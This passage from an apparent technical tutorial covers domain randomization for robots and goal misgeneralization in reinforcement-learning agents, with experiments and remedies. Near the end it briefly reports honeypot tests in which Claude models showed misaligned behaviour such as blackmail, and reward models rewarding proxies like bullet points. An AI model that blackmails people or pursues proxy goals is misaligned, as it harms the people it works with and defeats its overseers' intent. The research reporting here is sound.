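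*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that many of the non-causal variables had a stable relation to the response, while several causal ones did not. On this view, the theory's assumptions failed, so the experiment did not test whether causal predictors generalize better when those assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt also conclude that such data are unlikely to meet the assumptions. With similar tabular data and no reason to expect a drastic shift, using all the variables is the practical choice.

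### A checking procedure

Someone who does expect a reversal can check an invariant method before relying on it:

1. Before training, reserve one environment for choosing λ and other settings, and another for the final test. The first must weaken or reverse the suspected spurious correlation, or it will favour the wrong model. Reserving environments leaves fewer for training, so after choosing the settings, one can add the first back and retrain.
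2. Make sure that the final test reverses the correlation. If no natural environment does, build a test set that does, for instance from photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass. A hundred pictures give an accuracy to within about nine percentage points either way, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a small difference between methods.
3. Train ERM with the same network, the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing settings. If it is possible to remove the spurious feature, as with greyscale digits, also train ERM without it to see how well an invariant model could do.
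4. Report the accuracy and the average error for each environment separately. In the two-bit example, only the error reveals the reliance on colour.

If ERM does as well on the reversed test as elsewhere, it probably did not rely on the suspected feature, and the test gives no reason to prefer the invariant method. If ERM's accuracy drops sharply while the invariant method stays about as accurate as the model trained without the feature, the invariant method has worked for that feature.

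If both collapse, the next step is to find out why. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this by splitting the error into components. A simple test along these lines is to freeze the representation, train a new final layer on some labelled examples from the reversed environment, and measure accuracy on the rest. If accuracy recovers, the representation contains useful features but may still contain the spurious one, since the new layer can reverse its weight. Balancing the new examples so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label removes this ambiguity. If accuracy is still low, the representation has probably lost the invariant feature, and a weaker penalty or a different network is more likely to help than a new final layer.

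## Randomizing a simulator so that a robot ignores what does not matter

A spurious correlation often holds across natural environments, but someone who trains a model in a simulator can break it on purpose. Domain randomization draws the simulator's settings, such as textures, lighting, friction, masses and delays, at random throughout training, in the hope that the model will also work in the real world. Each draw creates a new environment by intervening on nuisance variables, which affect what a robot senses or how it moves but are not part of its task.

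### Why ordinary training drops a randomized feature

Suppose the river example ran in a simulator that replaced every gauge reading with a random number. The readings would no longer correlate with the water level, so least squares on the pooled data would give rainfall a weight of 1 and the gauge a weight of 0. More generally, let Z be a feature that is independent of the response Y and the other inputs X taken together. The average squared error of any predictor f(X, Z) is then

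E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(f(X, Z) − E[Y|X])²]

The first term is the same for every predictor. The second is zero only if the prediction ignores Z, so ERM learns to ignore Z without needing an invariance penalty or environment labels. For example, if a coin toss chose the colours in Colored MNIST, colour would predict the label correctly half the time and shape 75% of the time, so ERM would learn shape.

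IRM can need more environments than there are spurious features. Randomizing all of those features independently of the response and the invariant features removes this requirement, because it rules out every misleading combination at once. However, this only works if someone knows which features are spurious and can set them.

A network does not necessarily learn to ignore a randomized factor just because the factor is independent of the response. A camera's position, for example, is independent of where an object stands on a table, but it changes where the object appears in the picture. A network that trains with random camera positions should therefore infer the camera's position from the rest of the scene and correct for it.

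### Finding objects with random textures

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used simulated pictures to train networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. For each picture, they randomized the lights, the camera's position and angle, and the textures of the objects, table, floor, background and robot. They also added up to ten distractor objects. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checkerboards, and were not meant to look realistic. Any object could have any texture, so a network could recognize the right object only by its size and shape.

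The networks located eight kinds of geometric object in 480 real images with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, often in heavy clutter.

Tobin and colleagues also left out one kind of randomization at a time. Networks trained without distractors were almost as accurate as the others on a lone object, but with real distractors on the table their average error was 7.2 cm instead of 1.8 cm. Fixing the camera in training raised the error on a lone object from 1.3 cm to 2.0 cm. With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped markedly when the images had fewer than 1,000 combinations of textures and lighting. The formula above assumes unlimited draws, and with only a few textures a network can probably learn each one as a special case.

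A network trained in simulation without visual randomization can fail badly on real images. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a network to estimate the orientation of a cube in a robot's hand. Without randomization, its error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomization, its error was slightly higher in simulation, at 6.5°, but only 7.8° on real images.

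### The procedure for a robot

Training a robot to act, and not just to see, usually involves these steps:

1. Build a simulator and calibrate it roughly against the real robot.
2. Choose which parameters to randomize and a range for each.
3. At the start of each episode, which is one attempt at the task, draw a value for every parameter.
4. Train a policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, to earn the highest average reward over these draws.
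5. Test the policy on the real robot. If it fails there, widen the ranges, add parameters or improve the simulator. If it fails in training, narrow the ranges.

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the last step as trial and error, because a failed test on the robot does not show which parameter caused the failure.

### Pushing a puck under random physics

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the procedure to a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters, many over wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default, and the puck's mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real puck weighs about 0.2 kg). They then tested the policies on the real arm without further training.

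| Policy | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Memory, everything randomized | 25 of 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input, everything randomized | 14 of 20 |
| No memory, everything randomized | 8 of 12 |
| No memory, nothing randomized | 0 of 10 |
| Memory, masses of the arm's parts fixed | 14 of 22 |
| Memory, puck friction fixed | 13 of 27 |
| Memory, time between actions fixed | 5 of 17 |
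| Memory, no sensor noise | 3 of 12 |

Randomization clearly helped, since the memoryless policy never succeeded without it. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, because the difference between 25 successes in 28 trials and 8 in 12 could be chance. Which parameters are randomized seems to matter a great deal. A policy with memory that had never experienced sensor noise or irregular timing did worse than a memoryless policy that had, even though friction and mass are more obvious things to vary. With a packet of chips stuck under the puck, which nobody had simulated, the best policy still succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as before.

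### Letting the training set the ranges

Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of ranges for the simulator's parameters. Each range starts as a single value, calibrated on the real robot where possible. The algorithm repeatedly sets one parameter to an end of its range, draws the others at random and measures how well the policy does. It moves that end outward if the average result is good enough and inward if it is poor, so the task gets harder as the policy improves. Policies that trained on wide ranges from the start learned more slowly.

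They compared policies on a simpler task, in which a robot hand turns a block to a series of orientations. Each policy had 10 trials on the real hand. A trial ended when the hand had succeeded 50 times, dropped the block or run out of time.

| Ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
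| Widened automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The top two policies scored about the same in simulation but differed fivefold on the real hand. As with the cow classifier, success in familiar environments did not show what each policy depended on.

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the hand carried them out. The best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves in a sequence of 43. It completed the whole sequence in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. In those trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to get the angles from cameras, it never completed the sequence.

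Mehta and colleagues kept the ranges fixed and changed how often they sampled each part during training. In a simulated moon landing, they varied the main engine's strength between 8 and 20, with a default of 13. Weaker engines make landing harder. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained on strengths sampled uniformly from it.

Active domain randomization looks for informative simulator settings automatically. A classifier predicts from the agent's behaviour whether it is in the default environment or a randomized one. A second learner proposes settings and receives a reward when the classifier recognizes them, which happens when the agent behaves differently there. On two real-robot tasks, with 125 runs per method in each setting, the resulting policies performed at least as well as those from uniform sampling, and their results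 varied less.

Domain randomization is still widely used. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls it the dominant way to handle the mismatch between simulators and reality. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization of a Cart-Pole System* (2026) uses it to train a controller that swings up a pole on a moving cart and balances it. The controller is meant to run on the real machine without fine-tuning.

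### Ignoring a parameter and adapting to it

A policy can ignore the colour of a table without losing performance, because the best action is the same for every colour. But the best push depends on friction, so randomizing friction cannot produce an optimal policy that ignores it. If the policy has memory, it learns to estimate the friction and adapt. Otherwise, it learns a compromise across the different friction values.

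Consider a cart that is x metres from where it should be, and suppose that a command u moves it by b·u metres. The simulator draws b at random for each episode. A memoryless policy that commands u = −k·x leaves the cart (1 − b·k)·x metres from the goal, and the average squared distance after one step is smallest when

k = E[b] / E[b²]

If b is always 1, then k is 1 and the cart arrives in one step. If b is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, k is 0.92, and if b is uniform between 0.1 and 1.9, k is 0.79. On a real cart with b = 1, the k for the wider range leaves 21% of the remaining distance after each step, compared with 8% for the narrower range. Wide ranges make policies cautious in this way. In the extreme case, the motor may be wired backwards, so that b is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then k is 0 and the cart doesn't move.

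A policy with memory can give one small command, see how far the cart moves, work out b and finish on the next step. Its commands differ from cart to cart, but every cart reaches the goal. This consistent outcome suggests that the policy has a goal, whereas IRM looks for a mechanism that stays the same across environments.

The cube policy seems to adapt in this way. In 10,000 simulated trials, Akkaya and colleagues found that the time per flip of the cube fell by about 1.6 seconds over a trial, to roughly 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was little better than chance at the start of an episode but soon exceeded 80%. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50–60%, perhaps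 because mass matters less for this task. The network's accuracy shows only that the memory contains the information, so the effect of erasing the memory is better evidence that the policy uses what it stores.

### Bounds on the gap between simulator and reality

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, calculated how much reward a policy can lose by training only in simulation. (A different group developed iterative feature matching.) They assume M simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, and episodes of H steps. Training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average reward over the M simulators. The lost reward, or gap, is how much more the best policy for reality would earn there than the trained policy does.

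Their proof rests on a simple argument about averages:

- Suppose that some policy with memory loses at most C in every simulator, compared with the best policy for that simulator.
- The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses in the M simulators add up to at most M·C.
- No loss is negative, so the loss in the simulator that matches reality is at most M·C.

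It remains to find a policy for which C is small. If the simulators differ detectably, the policy can experiment until it knows which one it is in and then act optimally, and its loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of H. If some are too similar to tell apart, a more careful policy gives the bound

gap ≤ constant · D·√(M³·H·log(MH))

Here D is an upper limit on the average number of steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, an episode 100 times as long raises the bound only tenfold, so the bound per step falls to a tenth. Chen and colleagues also prove that growth with √H is unavoidable in the worst case. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to H, as it does for the cart that never moves.

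The result explains why memory matters, but it doesn't predict how a particular robot will perform. It assumes a finite D, which excludes tasks where the robot can make an irreversible mistake, such as dropping the cube. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* adds that all the bounds its authors know of require a finite set of possible actions, while most robots choose from a continuous range.

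Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to infinitely many simulators, assuming that the trained policy earns similar rewards in simulators close to reality. The main term of the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one, so widening the parameter ranges can loosen the bound. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters reduces that probability by a factor of 1,024 and, if nothing else changes, increases the main term by the same factor.

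Real data can make wide ranges unnecessary. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a method that fits the sampling distribution to recordings from the real system before training. According to *Learning When to Stop*, researchers have proved this method consistent, meaning that the fitted distribution approaches the real dynamics as the recordings accumulate.

For linear systems, the theory covers continuous actions and gives more specific advice. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate a system's parameters from N experiments and then randomize around the estimate. Their bound on the extra cost includes a term for the variance of the sampling distribution, so randomizing more widely than necessary makes the bound worse. If the range matches the remaining uncertainty and shrinks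 as data accumulate, the extra cost falls in proportion to 1/N, the best possible rate. Robust control, which prepares for the worst case in the range, can work with less data but has a worse bound once data are plentiful.

Two papers study how to compute such controllers. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that lowers the average cost at every step while keeping the sampled systems stable, and leaves nonlinear systems to future work. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems that a fixed linear controller can stabilize only if it uses recent history as well as the current state.

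### When the simulator or the ranges are wrong

Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires that reality be one of the simulators, or close to some of them. Tobin and colleagues list properties of real robots that simulators often lack, including flexible parts, play in the gears, wear and fluid flow. Randomizing friction cannot reproduce a worn gear if the simulator doesn't model gears. Arjovsky similarly argues that even a large family of simulated images probably contains none that looks like a real photograph, so a vision network has to extrapolate beyond its training data.

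Adding generic disturbances may help with effects that nobody has modelled. Akkaya and colleagues generated some of theirs with random neural networks. Their best policy could still turn the cube when they put a rubber glove on the robot hand or tied some of its fingers together, though they did not measure how often. But randomization did not make an older policy for turning the block robust to ordinary changes in the laboratory. That policy, trained on hand-chosen ranges, fell from an average of 18.8 successes to 4.0 when they reran it after changing the robot and the simulation.

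A range can also include settings in which the task is impossible. When Mehta and colleagues allowed engine strengths as low as 6, their method concentrated on engines too weak to land safely, and the agent learned poorly. Because the method recorded which settings it chose, the problem was visible before anyone tested a robot. Uniform sampling would have kept training the agent on the same impossible settings without revealing the problem.

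A policy that meets a safety limit on average across simulators can still exceed it on the real robot. Suppose the limit is one collision per hour, and a policy has none in 90 simulators and five per hour in each of the other ten. Its average of 0.5 meets the limit, but if the real robot resembles one of those ten, it will have five collisions an hour. *SPiDR* (2025) adds a margin to the average to account for the mismatch between the simulated and real dynamics. If the margin is large enough to cover the true mismatch, then keeping the average plus the margin below the limit keeps the real robot's collision rate below it too.

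### Choosing parameters by causal reasoning

In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) apply Peters and colleagues' result about intervening on every candidate, treating the reward as the response. They conclude that randomized settings need not be realistic, as long as whatever differs between simulation and reality also varies in training. Tobin and colleagues' success with checkerboards is consistent with this conclusion.

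They also prove that a change is safe if it alters neither the reward nor the consequences of the robot's actions. Changing the background meets this condition. But if a robot has to reach a red target, changing the target's colour in the image can make the image inconsistent with the reward. Randomization is useful because it teaches a policy to ignore the features that are randomized, but this is harmful when those features matter. For example, a driving policy trained with traffic lights of random, meaningless colours would learn to ignore traffic lights.

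The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it excludes friction and mass, which Peng and colleagues randomized to good effect. Combining the two results gives a rough guide:

| Role of the variable | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Affects neither the reward nor the consequences of actions | texture of the table | randomize widely and independently of everything else |
| Changes the consequences of actions | friction, delay | randomize over settings where the task is possible, and give the policy memory |
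| Determines what counts as success | colour of the target | vary it only if the reward changes to match |

What to randomize also depends on the sensors. Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height because their network had only one picture from an uncalibrated camera.

Mozifian and colleagues found that adding an explicit invariance objective improved on randomization alone. Their main method trains the representation to treat two pictures as similar if they lead to similar rewards now and later, and a variant adds the V-REx penalty. On a real robot arm, the two versions reached the target in 8 and 7 of 10 trials, compared with 5 of 10 for a policy trained without the objective. Ten trials are too few to establish a difference, but policies without the objective also tended to fail on unfamiliar backgrounds in simulation. These findings are consistent with the result that ERM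 drops a randomized feature, because that result assumes unlimited draws and these policies trained on only five environments at a time.

### Random physics and the robot's goal

Randomizing physics does not by itself separate goals that coincide in every training environment. If the designers of CoinRun had randomized gravity, friction and the colour of every wall but left the coin at the right-hand end, the agent could still have learned to run to the wall at that end.

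The same ambiguity can affect a robot. Mozifian and colleagues varied the background, the table and the arm's starting position, but each task had a single goal, and the target looked the same throughout. If such a target also stays in one place, a policy that moves the hand to a fixed point gets as much reward as one that locates the target, and a test on a real arm with the target in its usual place would not distinguish the two policies. Peng and colleagues drew a new target position for every episode and gave it to the policy as an input, so a policy that always pushed the puck to the same spot would have failed in training.

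## Training an agent to pursue the intended feature

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned the same or nearly the same reward in training. The standard example is the CoinRun agent that clears every obstacle but runs past the coin. More practice would probably help an agent that misses the coin because it falls into the first pit, but more practice with the coin at the wall would only make the misgeneralizing agent better at reaching the wall.

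Langosco and colleagues measure this distinction by comparing how probable the agent's path is under two hypotheses, that it is pursuing some goal and that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. They count an agent as misgeneralizing if its reward is low but its path is more probable under the first hypothesis. In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal. A policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when its starting point moved, had a probability of 0.07. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, which in the grid world was every accessible square. It quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

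### Four tasks with a proxy goal

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, using four games that generate new levels at random.

| Task | Training levels | Test levels | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin anywhere accessible | ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
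| Maze with a line | a yellow line, placed at random | a yellow gem and a red line | chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected every key before opening the last chests |

In the last task, the game rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. An agent that collects every key does well when keys are scarce. When chests are scarce, half the keys are useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them.

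The CoinRun agents might have been heading right or heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports the first explanation. But the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, made its highest predictions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

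### Moving some of the coins

The CoinRun training levels varied in layout, obstacles and scenery, but the coin was always at the end. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran to the end and missed the coin, and doing it in more levels reduced this further.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never trained with a moved coin collected the visible coin more often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

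In the cheese maze, the experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and varied the region's size. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent heading for the corner passes close to cheese that is two squares away, so its behavior barely differs from that of an agent seeking the cheese.

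### Why rare distinguishing levels may not be enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies what happens when distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour, are present in training but rare. Suppose these make up a fraction *a* of the training levels, and an agent that pursues the proxy loses a reward of *C* on each of them and none on the others. The agent's average loss in training is then *a*·*C*.

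Training never finds exactly the best policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum, it can produce an agent that pursues the proxy whenever a·C is at most ε. For example, let a be 0.001, C be 1 and ε be 0.01. Pursuing the proxy then lowers the average training reward by only 0.001, a tenth of the allowed shortfall, but the agent loses 1 on every new level where the goals differ.

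Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general, for rewards between 0 and 1, in their first theorem. If a is at most ε, some policy is within ε of the best in training but optimal for the proxy in deployment. In deployment, it loses more than b·C on average, where b is the share of deployment levels that distinguish the goals. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not that it will.

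If a is 0, no amount of training removes the possibility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for environments that are ambiguous between goals.

If a is small but positive, longer training can help because it reduces ε. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' environments, where 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the failure gradually disappeared after 200 million steps of ordinary training. With even fewer distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

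### Selecting levels by regret

A policy's regret on a level is the highest reward any policy could earn there minus the reward this policy earns. In the example above, the proxy has an average regret of only 0.001 in training, but its regret on a distinguishing level is 1. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, so with the same tolerance of 0.01, it must reject the proxy.

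Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, however common the distinguishing levels are there. The proof has three steps:

- A policy that can see the whole level could act optimally on each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.
- A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.
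- Its average regret over any mix of levels is therefore also at most ε.

The designer does not need to know what the proxy is, because the proof does not refer to it. But training must be able to select the levels that appear in deployment, and the reward must be correct on those levels. If the policy sees only part of each level, the guarantee weakens by the lowest worst-case regret that any such policy can achieve.

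Training on the levels where the agent earns the lowest reward would not work as well. If walls cut the cheese off from the agent, every policy earns 0, the lowest possible reward, so this method would select the level even though the agent can learn nothing from it. The level's regret is 0, because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels by low reward, about 80% of the selected levels were typically unsolvable, and the agents performed poorly even on ordinary levels.

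### Measured thresholds

In practice, an algorithm searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such algorithms. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of high-regret levels drawn from the training distribution. ACCEL does the same but also makes edited copies of stored levels. They ran each algorithm with two measures of regret. The exact measure used a graph search to find the best possible reward, and the estimate used the highest reward the agent had earned on the level. They compared both algorithms with domain randomization, which used a fixed distribution of levels.

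The experimenters varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%. The table shows the approximate share needed to prevent goal misgeneralization.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Domain randomization | Regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | 10% | 1% for every version, less for some |
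| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% | below 1% for most versions |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% | depends on the measure of regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Each of the other versions failed when distinguishing levels were too rare, because an algorithm that rarely encounters such levels has few chances to select them.

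In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earns a high reward by chance. The estimate of the best possible reward is then too low, which makes the agent's regret look small, and the algorithm skips the levels it should select. Exact regret avoids this problem, but one can compute it only for environments simple enough to solve by other means.

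When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The main experiments did not allow such edits. A regret-based search can therefore find the levels that matter without the designer identifying them, but only if the training distribution or the allowed edits can produce those levels.

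These thresholds vary by environment and agent. Moving 2% of the coins helped a great deal in CoinRun, whereas about 10% was needed with the cheese in the corner. The threshold also depends on how the agent receives its input. In the dish environment, the input showed the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one. When the dish also had only one channel, every method was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The extra channels made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on regret-based selection.

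### Colour, shape and random seeds

When the training data leave the goal open, details like the number of channels help decide which goal the agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined a case in which Langosco and colleagues' agents trained on a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. This apparent preference for colour over shape could also reflect visibility, because the game shrinks its images before the agent receives them, which made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained over 1,000 agents.

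Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. The agents' input may explain this. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, so a yellow object appears in the image's red and green channels but not in its blue one. Against a black background, an agent that finds its goal through the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem, and a person watching would conclude that it prefers yellow.

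To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how strongly each agent preferred a green line to a red one, which suggests which channel it relies on. This measure accounted for 56% of the variation across agents in preference for the yellow gem over the red line, so the channel explains much of that preference but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

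The agents within each experiment differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Even so, some preferred the green line and others preferred the yellow gem, though all were competent. In another experiment, only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A finding about one agent may therefore not hold for another trained in the same way.

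### The effect of earlier training

Developers often train a system in several stages with different objectives. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how earlier stages affect the goals an agent ends up with. The agents learned to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then another. Each agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. Some of the test objects had a new colour or one of two new shapes.

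To summarize an agent's choices, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. An agent chooses object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V_A and V_B are the two scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. The agents had only ever trained to reach one object at a time, so nothing in their training required consistent choices between objects.

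Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. This preference for shape is the opposite of the apparent colour preference in Langosco and colleagues' maze, which is another reason not to assume that either preference holds generally.

Brown and Young use a simple model to explain the effect of earlier training. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features. Suppose that level is 2, all values start at 0, and the values of an object's two features rise at the same rate.

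| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red diamond | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red diamond, then blue diamond | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the diamond shape is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so only 1 remains to be divided between red and diamond. This reproduces three of Brown and Young's findings:

- The agent still values blue, although blue plays no part in the second stage.
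- Repeating the diamond shape strengthens its value.
- Red, the new feature, gains less value than it would have without the first stage.

The fourth finding, from comparing the second and third rows, is that order matters when the two objects share a feature. If they share none, as with a blue cross and a red diamond, all four features end at 1 in either order. The agents also showed no strong effect of order in that case.

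In the fitted model, the values of different features are learned at different speeds and can affect each other. If all values start at 0, training on a black cross puts about 87% of the resulting value on the cross shape. The model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 87.1%, so what an agent trained on mattered far more than the order of the stages.

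Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of objects. Changing the seed can reverse an agent's preferences, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than their examples of single agents. They used one kind of network and one kind of task.

### Varied contexts for language models

Similar questions arise for language models, although the features a model might have learned are harder to list. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports an experiment that placed each fact inside templates of surrounding text and varied how many contexts it appeared in. In this setup the alternatives are clear: a model can learn either the association between the parts of a fact or something that depends on the template and fails in a new one.

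After about 3,000 training steps, models with intermediate diversity recalled facts best. Models with high diversity learned more slowly at first, but by 16,000 steps they had overtaken the ones with low diversity. For some kinds of template, models with very low diversity never learned to recall the facts in new contexts, however long they trained.

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, can also learn the wrong feature. If the better answers in the data tend to have more bullet points, a reward model may learn to reward bullet points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes adding two kinds of example. In the first, two answers differ mainly in one quality that ought to matter. The second pairs two answers with a question to which neither is relevant and labels them a tie, so the reward model has to learn not to reward bullet points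 when the content is irrelevant. These examples serve the same purpose as distinguishing levels. The ties are needed because a language model that rewrites an answer to change one quality may accidentally change others.

Varied contexts also seem to help language models that act as agents. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that adding small amounts of irrelevant information to an agent's observations improved its performance in unfamiliar domains. Anthropic reports that diverse training environments helped reduce its Claude models' misaligned behaviour in honeypot tests, which tempt a model to misbehave in situations unlike those in its training. Including definitions of software tools in the training data helped even when the model never used the tools. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the improvement from such additions "small but significant".

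Better performance and less misbehaviour are weaker evidence than the experiment on facts, because neither shows which feature the model now relies on. Success on one set of tests may also not carry over to others. Models have improved substantially on Anthropic's original tests for blackmail, but a broad search through other simulated settings, described in a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, still found concerning behaviour.

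### Help from a supervisor

If nobody can build enough levels that distinguish the intended feature from others before deployment, an agent could ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). One agent trained with the coin at the wall, and another trained with randomly placed coins. The second agent acted as the mentor and chose the first agent's action whenever the first agent asked for help.

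At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This helped it collect more coins, but it usually asked only at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask when a program detected an unusual observation. This worked better when the program analysed the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the better version and clearly better than asking when unsure, probably because random requests also come early in the level.

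To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. A program that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A program that received only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, mostly near ledges. The researchers suggest that the agent does not represent the coin at all. Training would naturally produce this, because an agent that can earn full reward by running right doesn't need to represent the coin. If an agent doesn't represent a feature, a program can't use the agent's internal state to detect that the feature has moved.

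A supervisor can also intervene during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused an agent's training in the cheese maze and asked the language model GPT-4 what might go wrong. 80% of its responses mentioned that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of the agent's paths through mazes with the cheese in random places, and trained a reward model on these comparisons. The agent finished its training on the original mazes with this reward.

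The agent generalized better than before for seven of the ten sizes of the region that contained the cheese, and about as well for the other three. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the corner, because the reward model can penalize an agent for going to the corner only when the cheese is elsewhere.

### A procedure for training

These results suggest the following procedure for someone who can change the training levels:

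1. List the proxies. Write down everything that goes with the reward in training, including the goal's position, colour and shape, objects near it and useful steps toward it, such as collecting keys. Check how each one appears in the agent's actual input, because a proxy that is easier to detect is more likely to win. A language model can help extend the list.
2. Build levels that separate each proxy from the intended goal. Moving the coin separates it from the wall, but not from other round yellow objects, which need levels of their own. Check that the reward is correct on every new kind of level, since training will otherwise reinforce the mistake.
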